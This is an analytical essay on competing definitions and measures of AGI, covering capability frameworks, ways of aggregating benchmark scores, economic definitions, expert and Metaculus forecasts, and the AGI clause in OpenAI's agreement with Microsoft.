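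Some apparent disagreements about AGI are about which level of performance the term requires. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view, that language models are already general, at Emerging AGI. They match Legg's definition with Competent AGI and the one in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI. Two people could therefore agree that a system is at the Competent level and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

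The percentiles are harder to reach than they look because they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A rating for written English, for example, compares it with people who are literate and fluent in English. If the tasks include surgery, contract law and Portuguese, hardly anyone reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of those tasks. So a system could fall short of Competent AGI and still have a wider range of skills than any living person.

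A general system has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues declined to say how many. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. They also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is *not* an AGI at a given level. These two rules conflict. If Walsh found a few trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, Astra would fail under the second rule but might pass under the first. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, so their framework names the possible results but gives no procedure for getting one.

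### A score out of 100

Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a procedure. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult", and it adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

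| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out who could know what | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
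| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided further. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2% each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1% each. Adaptation requires working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, so it scored 7% out of 10% for the domain.

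The equal weights emphasise breadth, but they lead to odd relative weights among narrower skills. Speed has ten parts worth 1% each, and one of them, moving a mouse pointer quickly, counts as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable.

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, the domain where the score depends most on what counts as part of the system. Users work around this gap by giving the model very long inputs or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can create a brittle illusion of generality, but Brockman thought the location of a system's memory was a detail. If a grader counted a notebook as full long-term storage, a system with GPT-5's other scores would get 67% instead of 57%.

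A score of 100% also requires more than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents mastery of everything tested, which a college degree does not imply. A professor who can't keep a beat would score below 100%. The battery omits physical skills and touch, specialised job knowledge, and languages other than English.

The definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can do the scoring. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system. On their website for the definition, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025 and can't be used to predict how GPT-6 Astra would do.

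### A profile with no total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, thought that earlier batteries, including this one, lacked robust comparisons with people. Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, starts from eight basic faculties:

- perception and generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text or movements
- attention, learning, memory and reasoning
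- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the number to ten.

To evaluate a system, testers first give it many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, the testers work out what share of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. If it beats 640 people out of 1,000 in reasoning, it is at the 64th percentile for reasoning. The result is a capability profile of ten percentiles, each with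 its uncertainty.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least 50% of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. The same share of people would be below the median in all ten, and a system exactly at the median would outscore only those people in every faculty. Few humans have a profile like that system's, with an average score in every faculty.

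The framework deliberately leaves out several things that matter in practice. It excludes speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately. It also excludes a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, and does not treat creativity as a separate faculty because people disagree about how to measure it. The profile does not replace testing a system on the job it will do.

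Tools can also make it unclear which ability a test measures. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any tools its developer has built in. But if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. They suggest at least giving the same tools to the people it is compared with, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't measure memory.

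Good tests for several faculties did not exist when Burnell and Kelly published the framework, so in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) they announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to build them. Entrants could choose to test learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, according to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), in which one entrant describes a benchmark for executive functions.

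In November, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam. It came with a second competition, which offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The exam covers 20 basic capabilities (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). It has 136 families of questions, or about seven per capability, which is too few for a precise profile, and the human sample is small. The exam is useful evidence about reliability, but it is not the battery that the framework calls for. The framework paper gives complete profiles only for three hypothetical systems.

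### How to combine uneven results

Readers of a ten-part profile will still want to know which of two systems is better overall. Suppose system A is at the 95th percentile in nine abilities and the 5th in one, while system B is at the 60th in all ten. An aggregation rule, which combines several results into one, determines how far A's strengths make up for its weakness.

The common averages belong to one family, the power means:

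$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the result for ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. The lower $p$ is, the more the weakest results count.

| Rule | A | B | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 86 | 60 | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else |
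| Geometric mean ($p$ approaches 0) | 71 | 60 | Doubling one result makes up for halving another |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 34 | 60 | Strengths make up for very little of a severe weakness |
| Minimum ($p$ approaches $-\infty$) | 5 | 60 | Strengths make up for nothing |

B overtakes A when $p$ falls below about −0.33. If A's score on its weak ability dropped from 5 to 0, its arithmetic mean would fall by only half a point, but its geometric mean would fall to zero.

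The Levels of AGI instead depend on how many abilities reach a given level. Morris and colleagues mention a requirement to pass 90% of the tasks as an example, but do not adopt it. If the percentiles refer to skilled adults and each ability counts as one task, A would be an Expert AGI under that rule and B only Competent. If the required share rose to 95%, A would drop below Competent and B would stay Competent.

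Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the power means to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The arithmetic mean was 58% (one point above the 57% total in the table), the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean about zero. To avoid choosing one value of $p$, Fourati averaged the results for all values from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

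The argument for this is that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because a weak component limits the whole system. Fourati illustrates it by raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0 to 30% and keeping its other scores the same. The arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. If poor memory does limit everything else, the larger increase better describes what a developer would gain by fixing it.

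But the 16% depends heavily on a technical choice. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39%, and no test can distinguish a millionth from a hundredth when a model has failed every task. The range of $p$ is also a choice. When scores are averaged over $p$ from −1 to 1, system A still beats system B, by 66.5 to 60, despite its near-total failure in one ability. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and would have to agree across many models to be good evidence.

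The scale on which testers express the results can matter as much as the rule. Suppose system C is at the 99.9th percentile in five abilities and the 20th in the other five, and system D is at the 65th in all ten. D has the higher average percentile, 65 to about 60. If abilities follow a bell curve and the testers average distances from the human mean instead, C has the higher average, 1.12 standard deviations to 0.39. The ranking changes because percentiles compress the differences at the top, where C is strongest.

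How the designers divide up the abilities also affects the total. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten domains and separate seeing from hearing. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, with memory as one and perception as another, so an equal-weighted average would give memory a much smaller share. Under the minimum rule, splitting a faculty can lower the result but cannot raise it, because a weakness that was hidden by averaging within the faculty may become the new minimum.

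The minimum also has a statistical drawback. If each of B's ten results has a typical error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten will average about 52, even though B's true level is 60 in every ability. Testing more abilities would lower that average further. A gate requires every ability to reach its own threshold, and testers can allow for such errors when they set the thresholds. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) uses gates to define levels of autonomous AI. With a gate at the 50th percentile in every ability, B passes and A fails.

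The right rule depends on how the result will be used. If A's weak ability is long-term memory, A is excellent for one-off questions but poor as a personal assistant. A firm loses little by choosing A if an employee can keep track of what A would need to remember. Someone who needs a single system for everything should look at the minimum score first.

The claim that a system is *generally* human-level is closer to the second case, because it implies that no ordinary kind of thinking is missing. Both batteries ultimately require this. Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues use an arithmetic mean, but they reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, so averaging affects how progress is reported but not whether a system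 qualifies as AGI. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile of domain scores along with the total.

### Whether intelligence has a single order

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that no aggregation rule could be the right one. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, much as Legg and Hutter do, and they see no correct way to sort and weigh the many kinds of goals and environments. For any proposed formula, they argue, another about as plausible will give a very different result. This would be true even of a formula that heavily penalised severe weaknesses, as Fourati's is meant to.

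They expect AI to remain what they call "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others. Human intelligence is "familiar" only in the sense that it resembles our own. It has gaps too, since people can't navigate by echolocation as dolphins do, or work out a hundred digits of pi mentally. If AI systems work in an unfamiliar way, they will also make mistakes that look unfamiliar to us.

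Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a model for miscounting some mugs, but not to Walsh, whose standard was matching *all* human cognitive capabilities. Astra misses that standard if there is a single ordinary task it cannot do.

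Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about some pairs of systems, such as A and B. Reasonable rules rank these two differently, and no further test result would settle which is ahead. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are easier to compare, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, and higher in seven. Every power mean therefore ranks GPT-5 at least as high as GPT-4, and so does any other rule that never lowers a system's overall score for doing better in a domain. This ranking depends on the choice of domains but not on their weights.

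An arbitrary scale can also be useful if everyone knows what it is. In 1985 athletics officials changed the decathlon points table, which moved Daley Thompson's total from the 1984 Olympics above Jürgen Hingsen's world record. Neither table measured athletic ability as such, but both let officials combine results from ten events to decide a winner. Because a decathlon total depends on the table officials choose, it would be a mistake to treat it as a fact they discovered about the athletes.

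### The common factor in AI scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale discards a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated, a condition researchers can check. If a model's results on all tests rose and fell together, one number would summarise them well, and the choice of weights would hardly matter.

People who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, a pattern psychologists call g. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the possible scores are missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level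 science.

Krakauer used principal component analysis. He first rescaled the five benchmarks so that each contributed one unit of variation between models, for a total of five. He then found the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variation. It captured 4.5 units, or 90%, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human test batteries. When he shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, the best weighted sum captured more than about 2.1 units in only 5% of the shuffles, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

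Progress over time is a much better explanation, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it, so a model counts as strong if it beats what one would expect for its date. The common factor still captured 77% of the variation, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. The two figures are consistent, since for five benchmarks with equal correlations $r$ the common factor's share is $(1 + 4r)/5$, which is 77% when $r = 0.71$.

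So on these five tests, a single number keeps about three quarters of the information about which models are unusually good for their age. Ilić and Gignac, in an earlier study that Krakauer cites, found a similar share, about 66%, across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They interpreted the factor as achievement, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to intelligence.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, has weaker support. The common factor captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories starting to specialise, but each group had only seven models. The shuffling test shows that both groups have a common factor, but not that the factor shrank. After September 2024 a second factor seemed to appear, separating difficult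 reasoning from broad recall, but that result rests on four models and Krakauer says it cannot be confirmed.

Krakauer also reports that after he removed the common factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Most of the effect, however, follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the common factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so an above-average remainder on one benchmark requires below-average remainders on others. This would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 even without trade-offs, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and PhD-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative because they suggest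 that these pairs share something beyond the common factor.

The strong common factor is evidence against treating every benchmark as a separate kind of intelligence. But all five core benchmarks consist of written problems in knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the areas where Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 strongest. None requires looking at a picture, following a spoken conversation or remembering what happened the day before.

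More benchmarks would not necessarily reveal the missing abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in Krakauer's table had also scored zero, a memory benchmark would have added a column of identical numbers, with no variation to analyse. The common factor would have looked as strong as before, even though none of the models could store long-term memories.

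## Economic definitions and the forecasts that depend on them

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This fits the view of an employer, who may not care about a system's capability profile as long as the work gets done. Under this definition, nobody has to decide how much a poor memory counts against good reasoning, because employers already put a price on each kind of work. A system with no long-term memory could qualify if it did enough of the work well.

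*Our vision for the future of AGI* uses OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", which describes ability rather than work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in April 2026 place less emphasis on AGI under either definition.

### What the charter leaves open

The charter does not separate desk work from physical work. Roofing and nursing are economically valuable, so a system without a robot body might do every desk job and still fall short of "most". The result could also depend on whether one counts hours or wages, since desk jobs tend to pay more and so make up a larger share of wages than of hours.

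The charter also does not say which humans a system has to outperform. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs instructions at every step, but perhaps not one that drafts contracts a lawyer has to reread before they go to the client. The charter does not mention cost. A system that does an accountant's job better than she does but costs three times her salary outperforms her, but her firm will probably keep her.

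It is also unclear whether a system must actually replace workers or only be able to. Aguilera Briones applied economic definitions to current AI and could not reach a verdict without evidence that AI was substituting for labour. One advantage of requiring such evidence is that statistical offices already count jobs. But the answer then depends on laws, unions and customers' tastes. For example, the same software could count as AGI in a country that lets it prescribe drugs but not in one that forbids it.

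The kinds of work that are economically valuable also change over time. Two hundred years ago most people worked on farms, and modern farm machinery outperforms them at most of what they did. The same machinery covers only a small share of today's jobs in a rich country. Work also loses economic value when machines make it cheap, so AI could take over one kind of work after another without ever doing most of the work that is valuable at the time.

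A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), avoided this problem by specifying a date and a list of tasks. Machines had to be able to do more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. Many narrow programs could together have met this standard, since no single system had to do all the tasks.

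### Ninety percent on average or in every occupation

Suppose an economy has ten occupations of equal size, each made up of ten equally important tasks. System A does every task in nine occupations and none in the tenth. System B does nine of the ten tasks in every occupation.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks it does | 90% | 90% |
| Lowest share in any occupation | 0% | 90% |
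| "At least 90% of tasks on average" | Passes | Passes |
| "At least 90% of tasks in every occupation" | Fails | Passes |
| Occupations it can take over completely | Nine | None |

The stricter rule favours B, even though B cannot take over any job. That makes sense as a test of generality, since A is useless in one whole field, but less sense as a warning about unemployment, because A could replace nine workers in ten.

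B's effect on employment depends on the tasks it can't do. If one person can do the remaining tenth of ten different jobs, employers need only a tenth as many people. But if the remaining task is being present in a classroom or on a ward all day, they need as many as before.

The average also depends on the assumption that occupations are equal in size. If the occupation A cannot do employs 30% of all workers, A covers 70% of the work by headcount and fails both rules.

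### One survey, two dates

In October 2023, a team led by the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team randomly assigned respondents one of two questions (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Of the respondents, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instructions for both questions were to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

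| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in 2022 survey | 50% date in 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw answers also differ. Respondents asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

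Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the order of the questions may be one cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without picturing any particular task.

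Some evidence suggests that respondents did not think through "every task". In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report when respondents expected AI to be able to do particular tasks. The 50% date was 27 years away for solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but 24 years away for *every* task. These combined forecasts are inconsistent, because AI cannot do every task before it can do each one. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since different random groups answered the two questions.

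Another difference is that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This would explain most of the gap only if respondents expected a disruption that would set AI back by decades.

One of two further possibilities the preprint mentions is that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If their answers were consistent, this can explain only part of the gap, because they expected that within 17 years AI would be able to wire a new house.

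The respondents may also have read "full automation" as actual adoption, despite the instruction to consider only capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it describes the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could easily do the same.

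Adamczewski found that the earlier date has been reported far more widely than the later one. PYMNTS, for example, ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, which also understates the criterion, since doing every task better and more cheaply than workers is well beyond human level. Adamczewski instead combines the answers to both questions and takes the median, which gives even odds by 2073. This is a sensible summary if both questions describe one event and the difference in wording is noise, but if respondents understood them as two events, 2073 is not a forecast for either.

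AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The 2026 review treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The dates in that survey reflect what researchers thought in the year GPT-4 came out.

### A forecast of what a panel will agree on

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

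- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post gives a different definition: a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best person, and drops the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. The results presumably refer to the two-part version, since they appear beside it.

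| | OpenAI's charter | 2019 survey | 2023 survey, tasks question | Expert panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much work | "Most" | Over 90% of tasks | Every task | At least 90% of tasks in every occupation covered |
| Physical work | Not stated | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Better than whom | "Humans" | Median paid worker in 2019 | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 |
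| Supervision | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated | "Unaided" | Not stated |
| Running cost | Not stated | Not stated | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
| Ability or use | Not stated | Ability | Ability | On sale, but not necessarily in use |

The panel's definition is clearer than the charter's but not stricter in every respect. If the ten occupations in the earlier example were all desk jobs, B could qualify as AGI but A could not, however well A did the other nine. A system that costs four times as much as a person could also qualify, although most employers would have little reason to switch unless they needed the speed.

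The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance by 2050 of

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

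or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people.

The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would first exist. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. One who expects the panel to mistake an impressive product for AGI should give a date earlier than their own estimate. The forecasts therefore combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about other panellists' judgement. For dates late this century, many of those panellists would have to be new members.

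This method is practical because a vote will always produce an answer, whereas nobody is likely to test a system against top professionals in every desk job. Relying on a majority is also safer than relying on one person. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, for example, describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030.

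Forecasts about a panel are also easy to report wrongly. In an earlier wave, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. Experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities, since someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of the panel will not. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The AGI question did ask for a probability, so its 80% can be read as the probability that a panel will vote a particular way.

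### Exact criteria and no criteria

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted when the first "general AI system" will be publicly announced. Barnett (2020) wrote the question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria. A single, unified system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test by text, image and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it
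- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a suitable robot body
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large exam-style dataset, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

None of the four tests measures economic value. A system could pass them all and be unable to do a paralegal's job, and a system that did every desk job in the world would fail if it couldn't build the model car. The third criterion sets both a minimum average score and a minimum score for each subject, so high scores in some subjects cannot make up for a very low score in another.

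The question can be settled by a demonstration, by a credible and confident statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or by a committee of Barnett and two AI experts. Brockman's "I think we're there" doesn't count as such a statement because he mentioned none of the four tests.

At some point between May and October 2026, the median forecast was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. The forecast has moved in both directions, though the criteria have stayed the same. The median was April 2030 in early 2025, according to an older copy of the Metaculus page, and October 2033 that autumn. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki.

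The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, came out on 8 October 2026 with nine predictions for the following year. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) does not define AGI, and *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains three of the predictions but not this one. Another prediction is that an AI agent that has spent a month working for customers will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, even though its underlying model stays the same. This prediction leaves some details open, but a company's records could show whether it came true.

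The report grades its own predictions and states that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". "AGI 2027" has a date, but without a definition of AGI it can hardly be wrong. Agüera y Arcas could mark it correct now, while Walsh could mark it wrong for as long as an eight-year-old can do something the best model cannot. Even "meaningful", a less ambitious word than "AGI", has already caused this problem. In 2025 the report predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery, and a year later it graded the prediction as partly correct because people disagreed about how significant the reported discoveries were.

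### Which differences come from the definition

Two forecasts can differ because people were asked about different things or because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Holding one constant helps separate the two causes. The 2022 tournament is useful for this because its superforecasters gave even odds that by 2060 AI would meet criteria much like those on Metaculus.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Gap |
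|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations, 2023 survey | Population and month | Question and its context | 69 years |
| "General" and "weakly general" AI on Metaculus | Site and time | Criteria | About 3 years |
| 15th and 85th percentile of researchers, tasks question, 2023 | Question and month | Individual beliefs | 43 years |
| 2022 and 2023 surveys, tasks question | Question | Year, and a wider sample | 13 years |
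| 2022 tournament and Metaculus in 2026 | Criteria, roughly | People and year | About 30 years |
| Expert panel and Metaculus in 2026 | Year | Criteria, people and resolution | Over 25 years |

The 69-year gap is the best evidence that wording matters, because random assignment rules out one group having been more optimistic to begin with. The gap doesn't establish that people hold two different concepts of automation, since the preceding questions also differed. The answer format had a large effect too. For the tasks question, respondents who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

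The researchers behind the 43-year spread all answered the same question in the same format, so most of the spread must reflect different beliefs, though some of them may have read the question differently. Other populations can be further apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a group it describes as junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

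The last row of the table cannot show how much of the difference in dates comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters' beliefs about AI progress. The panel's definition covers every desk occupation, while Metaculus requires only four tests, so the panel's date should probably be later. But people who choose to forecast AI on a website may also expect faster progress than invited experts do. Asking the same people both questions would show how much each factor contributes.

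Even when a question is defined precisely, forecasters can disagree about the answer and be wrong. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that any AI would get on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters predicted 60% or more. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the fifteen problems, reaching the 33% that the median expert had expected to take five years, as the institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

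Definitions that require AI to replace workers add another source of disagreement, because forecasters also have to predict what employers and workers will do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts to suppose that AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. On that assumption, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI. Their economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast it would arrive. Two economists could therefore agree on when machines will be able to do most jobs but disagree by decades about when machines will do them.

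## How definitions shape public accounts of AI progress

Most people read a headline about an AI claim rather than the criteria behind it. The headline is usually based on a company's description of a technical result, and the meaning of a word can change at each step.

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematics problems. The mathematician who keeps the list of those problems called this a serious misreading, because GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. OpenAI deleted the post. Eleven months later, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) retold the episode as an embarrassment for the company.

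The technical result was real, and it was useful because a problem can stay on a list of open problems when whoever maintains it has not heard of a solution. A model that finds the solution in an old paper saves mathematicians some work. But the vice president's post described finding a solution as producing one, which would be much stronger evidence of reasoning.

Huxiu reports only the mathematician's reaction, so it is unclear what readers concluded or how many saw the post but missed the correction. The correction could also mislead people. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, and this time it published 249 pages of manuscripts and proofs that a computer can check. Someone who remembered the first episode might dismiss the second because the two announcements sound almost identical.

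### The clause that depended on AGI

It is easier to trace what readers concluded about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, in which a definition of AGI had financial consequences. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Starting from that statement, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI.

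In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete criterion from documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the *ability* to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's requirement that AI outperform people at most valuable work. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the public knows of the threshold only through the press.

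The $100 billion threshold makes sense as a commercial term because it marks the point at which OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. It is a poor measure of intelligence, however, because earnings also depend on competition. A company with no competitors could earn $100 billion from a mediocre product, and a price war could keep a company with a brilliant product from earning anything.

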